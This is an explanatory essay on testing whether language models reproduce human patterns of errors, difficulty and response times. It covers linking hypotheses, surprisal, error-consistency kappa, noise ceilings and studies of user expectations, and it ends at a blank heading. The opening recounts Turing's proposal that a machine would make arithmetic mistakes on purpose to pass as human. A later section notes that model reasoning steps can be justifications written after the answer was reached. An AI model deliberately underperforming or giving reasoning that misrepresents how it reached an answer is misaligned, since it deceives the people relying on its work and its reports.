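# Testing whether language models show human patterns of performance, not only human scores

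## What a performance signature is and why a score can miss it

The idea of judging a machine by its pattern of performance, as well as by how often it is right, goes back to the first years of computing. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and then answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. A person adding by hand would make the same error if they forgot to carry the one from the tens to the hundreds.

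That reply would earn nothing on an arithmetic test, but it is a good one in Turing's game because a quick and correct answer would give the interrogator a reason to suspect a machine. Turing expected critics to object that "deadly accuracy" would unmask the machine, and he answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. The mistakes would have to be of the right kind, and he thought a mechanical fault would probably produce the wrong kind.

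A performance signature is a regular pattern in how people perform a task, such as which items they miss, what errors they make or which items slow them down. A total score shows very little of this. If a person and a computer program each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they may have missed the same 20 questions or 20 entirely different ones.

People asked which of two digits is larger, for example, answer faster and more accurately when the digits are far apart, such as 2 and 9, than when they are close, such as 8 and 9. Moyer and Landauer reported this distance effect in 1967, and later experiments found it when people compared the sizes of other things, including animals. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, 2023) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that people place numbers along a "mental number line" on which distant points are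 easier to compare than neighbouring ones. Adults get nearly all such comparisons right, so a score would almost completely hide the effect, which appears in response times and occasional errors.

### Looking for the effect in a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word may take several. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability will be on "Paris". To produce a longer passage, the program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers when it is asked again.

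Shaki and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the generation before GPT-4, for the distance effect. They could not simply time it, because its response time depended on the length of the prompt and had nothing to do with the content. They used the next-token probabilities instead, and defined the model's confidence as the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of the two permitted answers:

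confidence = P(right answer) / (P("yes") + P("no"))

A model's low confidence stands in for a slow or error-prone human response. This is a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a measurement on a model relates to one on people.

The researchers asked GPT-3 whether one animal is smaller or bigger than another. One set consisted of ant, rat, goose, wolf, donkey, bear and whale, and they asked about each pair in 240 ways, changing the order, the comparison word, singular and plural, and the punctuation. GPT-3 was more confident when the animals were further apart in size. With numbers, it was at first too certain for any difference to appear, so the researchers made the question less direct. They stated that x was one number and y another, then asked whether x was less than y, and the distance effect appeared there too. It did not appear for the order of letters in the alphabet. For months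 the effect was reversed, and GPT-3 was more confident about neighbouring months than about distant ones.

Shaki and colleagues concluded that the effect holds for comparisons of size but not of order, and they leaned towards the view that GPT-3 had something like a mental number line. They thought text frequency was a poor explanation because they expected comparisons of consecutive numbers to be more common on the internet than comparisons of distant ones. The data are limited support for these conclusions. The analysis of the seven animals covers about 5,000 queries, but these come from only 21 pairs, all put to one model, with changes of punctuation used in place of a sample of participants. The rise seen for animals and numbers also did not appear for the alphabet. The study is now dated (GPT-4 came out while they were writing it), but its breakdown by distance showed a resemblance to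 people in one domain and a reversal in another, neither of which the share of correct answers would have shown.

### One success, many possible processes

The term "signature testing" comes from research on animals. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) complained that for over a century researchers had compared human and animal minds by asking whether the animal could solve a problem, which he called success testing. He thought this had produced plenty of debate and little progress, because an animal may solve a problem differently from a human. He proposed looking instead for the limits, errors and biases that go with a particular way of processing information, an approach he said Turing had inspired.

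*The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) describes a "many-to-one mapping problem", in which several different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not identify the process. Success testing judges an animal or machine by whether, or how often, it solves the task, while signature testing judges it by whether its errors, biases and other patterns match those of a known kind of processing.

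New Caledonian crows can come up with the trick of dropping stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food. They pass a test of success, but passing doesn't establish that they used insight. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* reports that the crows did not attend to the weight of the objects while doing this, but it still leaves open three explanations. The birds may have been trying to extend their reach and let go when the object proved too short. They may have learned that touching the platform with their beaks brings food, and extended this to touching it with other objects. Or they may have understood that contact makes the platform fall, though other experiments count against that. A signature test can rule out some possible mechanisms, but it often leaves more than one.

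Cognitive scientists had already met the same problem with computer programs. Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* gives two early conversation programs as examples. PARRY imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and psychiatrists could not reliably tell its conversations from those of real patients. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist so well that some users were hard to convince that it was not human. But Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had not tried to model language understanding. The program fitted the user's sentences into templates and built its replies from those.

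The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same sequence of steps, built from the same basic operations. During a short conversation, ELIZA came close to weak equivalence with a therapist, but it was far from strong equivalence. Equal benchmark scores don't establish even weak equivalence, since two systems can have the same total and disagree on a large share of the items.

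### Three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence

Nobody can watch a mental procedure directly, so psychologists infer it from its by-products. Newell and Simon called these second-order effects. They are features of behaviour that serve no purpose in the task but result from how the person carries it out. Pylyshyn sorted the useful ones into relative complexity, errors and intermediate states.

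Relative complexity is the order of difficulty among problems. A correct theory of human processing should predict which problems people find harder, and response time is the standard measure of difficulty. The method goes back to the nineteenth-century Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders. He gave people a mild electric shock to the foot and timed how long they took to press a key. Then he made them choose between two keys according to which foot had felt the shock. The second task took longer, and Donders interpreted the difference as the time needed to make the decision. His subtraction works only if adding the decision stage doesn't change the other stages, and critics were questioning that assumption before the end of the century.

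Saul Sternberg's memory-scanning experiments of the 1960s avoided the difficulty by keeping the stages fixed and varying the amount of work within one of them. A participant memorizes a short list, sees a probe item and says as quickly as possible whether it was on the list. Suppose checking one item takes a constant time *b* and everything else takes *a*. If people always check the whole list (an exhaustive search), the response time for *n* items is *a* + *bn*, whether the answer is yes or no. If they stop when they find a match, a "no" still requires *n* checks, but a "yes" requires (*n* + 1)/2 on average, so response time for "yes" answers rises half as steeply with list length. Both procedures give the same answers, so no score could distinguish them. Sternberg found response times that fitted the exhaustive search, although it looks more wasteful.

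Differences in accuracy between conditions can also serve as a performance signature when there are no response times to compare. Dawson trained very simple artificial neural networks to estimate how likely a reward was from combinations of cues, and they did far worse in one condition than in the rest. When he then gave the task to people, they were also less accurate where the networks had done badly, so the order of difficulty matched.

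The pattern of people's errors carries information that the number of errors does not. People who glimpse a letter briefly mistake an E for an F or an L more often than they make the opposite mistakes. Dawson and Harshman explained this in 1986 by supposing that the visual system collects a letter's strokes one at a time. An E has one vertical and three horizontal strokes. Missing the bottom stroke leaves an F, and missing the upper two horizontal strokes leaves an L. Mistaking an F or an L for an E would require adding strokes that were not on the screen. A different theory of letter recognition might predict the same overall error rate, but it would also have to predict this asymmetry.

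Intermediate states are the points a system passes through on its way to an answer. Newell and Simon studied them by having people think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. The right-hand column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry, and a solver who says this aloud reveals one such state. From one participant's record, Newell and Simon drew a graph of 238 states, inferred 14 rules that would lead from one state to the next, and built a program from them. The program reproduced about 80 per cent of the graph.

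The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Newell and Simon checked the program against the same record they had taken its rules from. Pylyshyn (1980) warned in *Computation and cognition* that a computational model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any set of observations after the fact. He therefore asked for independent evidence both for the procedure and for the basic operations it uses. His test for the basic operations was that a fixed operation should not change when a person's beliefs change. In one line of experiments, people scanning a mental image of a map took longer to reach distant places, which looked like a built-in property of mental images. Liam Bannon then changed the instructions so that participants no longer had to press a button on "arriving" at the second place and only had to give its compass bearing from the first. The relation between distance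 and time disappeared.

So a response-time pattern may come from how people understand the task. Philosophers have also questioned more broadly, as in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, whether any such behavioural evidence can decide between rival computational models unless the models' states correspond to states of the brain.

### What people expect of a model

Where a model fails also matters in practice. Nobody can try a general-purpose model on every task before relying on it, so users see a few answers and extrapolate, using habits they learned from dealing with other people. A person who can do multivariable calculus can also do ordinary calculus, but the same may not be true of a model.

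Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this habit a formal definition. Their human generalization function describes how much a person expects a model to answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. It matters because it affects which questions people go on to ask. An ordinary benchmark averages a model's success over a fixed set of questions. In use, the average runs over whatever users choose to send:

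performance in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because h depends on the model, a more capable model can get a larger share of its user's questions wrong. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a user who realizes this sends it only arithmetic. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and sends it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds come equally often, this model gets a third of its questions wrong, while the more limited model gets none wrong.

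Vafa and colleagues measured the function with an online survey built on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision, since a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, has no bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore steered the survey towards pairs likely to change beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples. The changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them from the text of the questions. Given one case in which beliefs changed and one in which they did not, BERT ranked the two correctly about 81 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for a baseline that used only whether the answer shown was right.

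They then used BERT's predictions as a stand-in for users' expectations and compared them with the actual answers of eight models. The score for each question was *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model was right, *b* is the predicted human belief that it would be right, and *α* sets the weight given to mistakes. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, at 0.569. At the highest *α* tested, which corresponds to a user who wants 99 per cent certainty before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca came first, at 0.392. The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence.

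The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost identical wording. Seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

The reversal at high stakes is a weaker finding than the headline suggests. The eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they come from 500 sampled pairs with simulated human beliefs. Vafa and colleagues also divide each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so at high stakes the score mostly reflects how strongly people expected success on the questions the model failed. That expectation was a little over 60 per cent for all eight models. The number of questions a model failed has little effect on the score, so a model that fails less often can rank last even if it does its users less harm. Newer models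 have since replaced all eight.

This study offers only limited evidence on whether people predict another person's performance better than a language model's. In a small side experiment on school chemistry and logic puzzles, participants' confidence tracked the accuracy of human answerers more closely than that of language models. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan attributed this to the models' lack of human patterns of expertise, though he said users might improve with practice.

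*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In a laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes a cruder habit of deciding that a model simply can or cannot do something.

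Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) ran the most direct later test, reported in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 per cent right against the human average of 67. Its successes did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. Participants who had to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply as when they were predicting a person. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one.

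This led to worse decisions in a further experiment, in which participants chose 60 times whether to hand a problem to a human or to the AI. The researchers had picked easy problems on which humans did better (78 per cent against 66) and hard ones on which the AI did better (66 against 23), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI. By the end, 34 per cent of participants were using the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its replies like a chatbot, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a featureless "black box". The groups were small, with under 60 people in each, but the direction of the difference supports the idea that users were basing their expectations of the AI on people.

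Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a test outside the laboratory, using a parenting chatbot that sometimes answered the wrong question. They compared how parents reacted to two kinds of equally useless reply. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, the chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. After seeing the stranger kind of error, 39 per cent of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent after the more understandable kind. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were good, and the strangeness of a mistake was poor evidence that its other answers were bad.

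*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, found more mixed results. In it, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They did not differ significantly by where the errors fell, averaging 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones. However, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI in general more than failures on hard ones did.

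One possible reason is that both patterns were easy to spot. It is odd for a tool to fail on simple diagrams, but people can learn that it does from ten examples in order of difficulty, whereas the parents had seen only scattered mistakes with no visible rule. Anthis and colleagues therefore distinguish being predictable from being human-like. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, and people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does. If this is right, a human-like pattern of errors helps users mainly because they already know it, and another pattern would work as well if they could learn it quickly. The experiment did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, and the researchers propose testing that next.

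## How a comparison between people and a model is built and scored

People and language models produce different kinds of data, since a person reads a sentence and presses a key after some delay, while a model takes in tokens and returns probabilities. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, divide the comparison into three stages. Researchers first adapt the human task so that a model can take it. They then choose a linking hypothesis, which turns something the model produces into a prediction about people. Last, they compute how well the predictions fit the human data. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, later added a fourth stage, which repeats the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same one, because a fit by a single model shows only that such a fit is possible.

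### Adapting the task

The first stage converts the instructions, stimuli and permitted responses of a human experiment into text that a model can answer. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test, people complete a grid of shapes that change according to a rule. Webb and colleagues replaced each shape with digits for its type, size and colour, and kept the rule. Shah and colleagues say the digit version "arguably" preserves the reasoning. It also makes part of the task easier, because a person looking at the grid has to notice which features matter.

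Timed memory tasks change more when they are converted to text. For *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote text versions of 13 laboratory tasks and gave them to 54 models. In one original task, people tried to learn a list of 16 words over five rounds. They recalled an average of 7.2 words in the first round and about 1.5 more with each further round. In the text version, the list stayed in the model's context, the text it can draw on while answering. The models produced 13.5 words in the first round and then got very slightly worse. They were copying from a visible list rather than learning it as people did, and Hou and colleagues do not treat the models' scores as a measure of learning or retention.

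They also didn't test anyone on the text versions and relied on published human data instead, so any gap between people and models reflects differences in both the test-takers and the tests. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, partly solved this problem by giving 50 people text versions of their memory tasks. For example, participants saw digits on a screen, whereas in the classic experiment someone reads them aloud. But each digit disappeared from the participant's screen, while a model still had access to the whole sequence.

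The response format can also cause failures, because a model has to interpret the prompt correctly as well as have the knowledge to answer it. Shah and Varma cite a model that was supposed to give the number of the grammatical sentence in a pair and instead wrote that clear communication is fundamental for safety. Researchers have to decide whether to count such a reply as an error or discard it, and the choice changes the score.

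### Linking hypotheses

**Similarity.** Inside a model each token is a vector, a long list of numbers that the model recalculates in a series of layers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike they are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Under one linking hypothesis, people should judge a robin to be a more typical bird the closer the vector for "robin" is to the vector for "bird". Under another, people should take longer to compare two numbers whose vectors are more alike. By that measure, language models show the distance effect that Shaki and colleagues looked for in GPT-3's answer probabilities.

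Researchers have to choose which layer to use, how to treat a word that the model splits into several tokens, and whether to represent a category by its name or by the average of its members' vectors. Theory does not determine these choices, and each can change which items come out as similar. The method also requires access to the vectors, which makers of commercial models often do not provide.

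**Surprisal.** The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to it in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | context)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up their surprisals. The linking hypothesis, which goes back to Hale (2001) and Levy (2008), is that a word's difficulty for a reader rises in a straight line with its surprisal:

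difficulty = a × surprisal + b

Here *a* is positive, and *b* may vary with the preceding text.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, objects that this equation rules nothing out until someone specifies which language model supplies the probabilities. For any set of difficulties *d*, each possible next word can be given a probability proportional to e^(−d). Suppose a sentence can continue with one of three words, whose difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. Their probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In natural logarithms their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which is the difficulty minus 0.59 in every case. The equation fits these difficulties perfectly, and it would fit any other three just as well.

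The solution is to choose the language model for reasons unrelated to reading times. Most researchers have used models trained to predict ordinary text. This gave a testable prediction that models which predict text better should also predict reading times better, but results from the largest models contradict it. Many studies have also compared a range of models and reported the ones that best fit the reading times, so reading times again influence the choice of model. Cotterell would prefer to derive the model from independent facts about readers, such as the limits of their memory. The paper *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes the related complaint that much recent work with large models no longer specifies how readers represent a sentence or what operations they perform on it.

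**Answer probabilities.** When the human data are choices, the comparison can be much more direct. Researchers put the participants' question to the model and compare its probability for each option with the share of people who chose it. They can read the probabilities from the model or estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers. Either way, they assume that random variation within one model can stand in for differences among many people. Small changes of wording can shift the answers considerably. Some models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, which inflates their agreement with people wherever "yes" is the common human answer.

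Psychologists often ask people how sure they are of an answer, and models can be asked too. Hou and colleagues did this with a set of two-choice questions. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.714 for people and 0.573 for the models. When they used the token probabilities of the two options as the measure of confidence instead, the result was 0.705 for the 48 models where the calculation was possible. Within a given model, the two kinds of confidence were only weakly correlated. The models looked clearly worse than people at telling when they were right if judged by stated confidence, but about the same if judged by token probabilities.

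**Reasoning tokens.** The newest link applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It maps the number of reasoning tokens onto human response time, so problems that take the model more tokens should also take people longer. Shah and colleagues call this promising but give several reasons for caution. A model may write more because the prompt asks for a particular format. The steps may also not reflect how the model reaches its answer, since models sometimes write justifications for an answer they have already reached. In some cases researchers could find the answer in the model's internal state before it had written the first step.

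Shah and Varma worry most about "distal" links, where the quantity measured in the model is very different from the one measured in people. An example is linking the log probability of a word to the time a reader spends on it. Even if the two are correlated, it is unclear whether the model explains the reading time. If they are not, the model may work differently from people, or the link may be wrong. Comparing the model's choices with people's choices is more direct, but the result depends more on the prompt.

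Shah and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same pattern under several links. This is good advice if researchers report every link they tried, but reporting only the successful ones makes a chance match more likely with each link added.

### Scores for reading times, items and choices

The third stage takes the human data and the model's linked predictions and produces a measure of fit. For reading times, researchers usually fit two regressions. A simple version of the larger one is:

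time = β₀ + β₁ · length + β₂ · rarity + γ · surprisal + error

The baseline regression leaves out the surprisal term and predicts each word's reading time from its length and rarity alone. The likelihood L of a regression is the probability density it gives to the times that readers actually took. The score is the average gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal:

ΔLL = (1/N) Σ [log L_with(tᵢ) − log L_baseline(tᵢ)]

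A gain of 0.01 means that adding surprisal makes each observed time about 1 per cent more likely on average. Researchers compute the gain on data they did not use for fitting, because an extra predictor nearly always improves the fit to the data used to set its weight.

The gain also depends on what is in the baseline. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), the baseline contains a word's position, length and frequency, and the larger regression adds three surprisal terms at once. Two of these terms account for the effect that a difficult word often has on the words after it. The baseline in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) already includes the surprisal of the two preceding words, so the gain reflects the current word alone. The two studies' figures are therefore not directly comparable.

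A gain of zero may mean that surprisal has no reliable relation to reading time, or that it has one whose shape the regression cannot represent, as *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) points out.

The regression sets γ to whatever value fits best, so ΔLL gives little information about whether surprisal predicts the right size of slowdown. For example, readers slow down when a sentence has led them to a wrong interpretation that they must revise. Models assign higher surprisal at that point, but *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that the increase is too small to account for the full human slowdown. A model can have a respectable average ΔLL on ordinary text and still underpredict this slowdown.

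For accuracy on separate items, the usual score is the Pearson correlation between the share of people who get item *i* right, hᵢ, and the model's probability of getting it right, mᵢ:

r = Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ (mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all items. Subtracting them removes any difference in overall level, so a model that is exactly 30 percentage points worse than people on every item has a correlation of 1. A model can also have a high correlation across all items but fail in the few conditions that the experiment was designed to compare.

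When the data are individual choices, researchers can score the probability that a model gave to what each person actually did:

score = −(1/N) Σ log P(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the person's choice on trial *i*, and lower scores are better. *Centaur* (2024), which describes a language model trained on human choices, uses this measure. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69 in natural logarithms. Suppose people choose option A 70 per cent of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61. One that gives it 0.99 also predicts the more popular choice correctly, but scores 1.39, about twice as bad as guessing, because the measure heavily penalises false certainty. The measure does not show whether a model making its own choices would produce a human-like sequence, because it assesses one choice at a time, and in *Centaur* the model is given everything the person did earlier in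 the session.

### Agreement on which items go wrong

None of these scores directly counts how often a particular person and a model stumble on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that does, called error consistency, and used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. Observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. Two test-takers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree on some items by luck alone, and the expected share is:

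c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, applied to right and wrong answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Error consistency is 1 when a person and a model miss exactly the same items, 0 when their errors coincide as often as chance predicts, and negative when their errors coincide less often than that.

Suppose a person and two models each answer the same 100 questions and miss 20. Chance agreement between the person and either model is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Of the 20 questions the person misses, Model A also misses 15 and Model B misses 3.

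| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Only the person wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Only the model wrong | 5 | 17 |
| Both right | 75 | 63 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | −0.06 |

Model A's kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. Model B's is (0.66 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about −0.06. Chance alone would produce four shared errors, so Model B's three shared errors are not evidence that it tends to miss the same questions as people.

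Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two accuracies are equal, kappa can be read as the share of questions on which one copies the other's success or failure. Model A's result would be expected from a system that copied the person's success or failure on 69 per cent of the questions and answered the rest independently, with 80 per cent accuracy.

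Kappa values in real experiments can be far lower. In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people named objects in images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was about the same, 0.066, between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Between the two networks, it was 0.711.

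Kappa is hard to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy. Suppose Model C misses only 5 of the 100 questions, all among the 20 that the person missed. Its errors overlap with the person's as much as possible, but observed agreement is 0.85, chance agreement is 0.77 and kappa is only 0.35. If a model makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the person does. A model can therefore get a low kappa because it is more accurate than people. Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right half the time, because kappa then gives the share of copied responses whatever the model's accuracy.

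They also found that kappa is imprecise. In their simulations, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. It would be roughly twice as wide with 100 questions, so 100 questions are enough to separate Model A from Model B but not to rank two models with kappas of 0.5 and 0.6.

Kappa also leaves out which wrong answer each side gave. On the 15 questions that Model A and the person both missed, they might have chosen the same wrong option every time or never. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. With four options and random errors, the rate would be one in three. A higher rate does not necessarily mean shared processing, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

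### Comparing overall scores

Other measures return to total scores but look at their spread. Wang and colleagues compare the distribution of people's scores with the distribution of a model's scores over repeated runs. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of work needed to reshape one distribution into the other:

W₁ = ∫ |F_people(t) − F_model(t)| dt

F(t) is the share of scores that are *t* or lower. When both sets contain the same number of scores, one can find the distance by sorting each set from lowest to highest and averaging the gaps between scores in the same position. If three people can repeat 5, 7 and 9 digits and three runs of a model reach 6, 8 and 10, the distance is 1 digit.

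Wang and colleagues divide the scores by the possible range and report 1 − W₁ as "humanlikeness". In the example, this would be 0.95 if scores could run from 0 to 20 and 0.90 if they could run from 0 to 10, so the result depends partly on the length of the scale the designers chose. The result is unaffected by which items anyone missed, so Model A and Model B are both at distance zero from the person. In the memory experiments, some models moved closer to the human distribution while still forgetting differently from people.

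Hou and colleagues express a model's distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

distance = |m − h̄| / s

Here *m* is the model's result, h̄ is now the average result across people and *s* is the standard deviation of people's results. Dividing by *s* puts different tasks on one scale, but it also makes a model look closer to people on tasks where people vary widely. If people average 80 per cent and a model gets 70, the model is 2 standard deviations away when *s* is 5 points and half of one away when *s* is 20.

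### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human performance would not fit human data perfectly. A typical model makes the same prediction for everyone, but people respond differently from one another, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) explains. The same person can also respond differently from one occasion to the next. When participants in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) saw the same everyday reasoning problems twice, their accuracy the first and second time correlated at only 0.60. The noise ceiling is the best fit that any model could achieve given this variation.

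For correlations, researchers often estimate it by splitting the participants at random into two halves, averaging the responses to each item within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. Half the participants give noisier averages than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation upwards:

R = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

The highest expected correlation between a model and the full group's averages is √R, where R is the reliability of those averages. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates this ceiling by randomly splitting 25 participants into halves 20 times. If the halves correlate at 0.60, for example, R is 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87.

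Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers commonly forget to take the square root of the reliability, R, when calculating the ceiling. If R is 0.75, the ceiling is 0.87, and a model that correlates with people at 0.65 has reached 75 per cent of it. Dividing 0.65 by R instead gives 87 per cent.

The model's results can be noisy too, if it answers each item only a few times. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula for the combined effect:

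r_observed = r_true × √(R_people × R_model)

That study compares models with models, but the formula holds for any two noisy measurements. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as about 0.60. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the items hard for the model are quite different from those hard for people.

How good a model's score looks also depends on whether the ceiling represents a typical person or an ideal model. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both. The typical-person ceiling is the average correlation between one rater and the mean of the others. The ideal-model ceiling is the correlation that a model free of individual quirks would have with the mean of all raters. Suppose 25 people rate a set of items and any two of them correlate at 0.30 on average. A typical person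 then correlates with the mean of the rest at about 0.52, while the ideal model would reach about 0.96. A model at 0.60 would predict the group better than a typical person does but still fall far short of the ideal model.

Kappa has a similar human benchmark. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, reports an average kappa of 0.489 between pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and people would be close to that average and well above the kappa for some of the human pairs.

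For choices, the limit comes from what *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) calls the "irreducible stochasticity of human responses". In the earlier example, where people chose option A 70 per cent of the time, the best expected score for a model given only this percentage is 0.61.

The ceiling is itself an estimate, and if it is too low, every model looks closer to people than it is. Maier and colleagues analysed the common methods for estimating it from brain recordings and found that they underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. One method treats stable differences between people as noise. Ceilings for behaviour can also be too low when participants follow different strategies. A model that has information about each participant can then score above a ceiling that treats those differences as random.

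## Reading times and next-word prediction

Reading suits signature testing because every word of a text gives a separate measurement. In self-paced reading, a participant presses the space bar to reveal each word and hide the previous one, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, people see the whole text and read normally while a camera follows their gaze. Researchers can measure how long readers look at a word when they first reach it and how long they spend rereading earlier words. Self-paced reading cannot capture rereading because earlier words are hidden. A difficult word can also slow reading of the next word or two, so researchers usually examine several words together.

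### Why an unexpected word should take longer

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out the two main arguments for surprisal theory, the linking hypothesis that ties a word's difficulty to its surprisal. In Hale's version, a reader keeps track of every grammatical structure that the sentence could still turn out to have, each with a probability. A new word eliminates some of them, and its surprisal depends on how much probability survives:

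surprisal(w) = −log [P(structures that fit the text including w) / P(structures that fit the text before w)]

A word that had a probability of one eighth, given the words before it, has a surprisal of 3 bits. Levy showed that surprisal also measures how much a reader's beliefs about the sentence change when the word arrives. If the effort of changing those beliefs is proportional to the size of the change, reading time should increase with surprisal.

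To test the theory, researchers need the probabilities that readers assign to words. The traditional method is the cloze task, in which people continue a fragment such as "I purchased a" and researchers count the answers. "Banana" will turn up occasionally and "cassowary" almost never. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that distinguishing the probabilities of two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. These differences matter because the theory relates reading time to the logarithm of a word's probability, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should save a reader as much time as a rise from 0.01 to 0.99. Psychologists adopted language models because they give a probability for every word, however unlikely.

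### From better fit to worse

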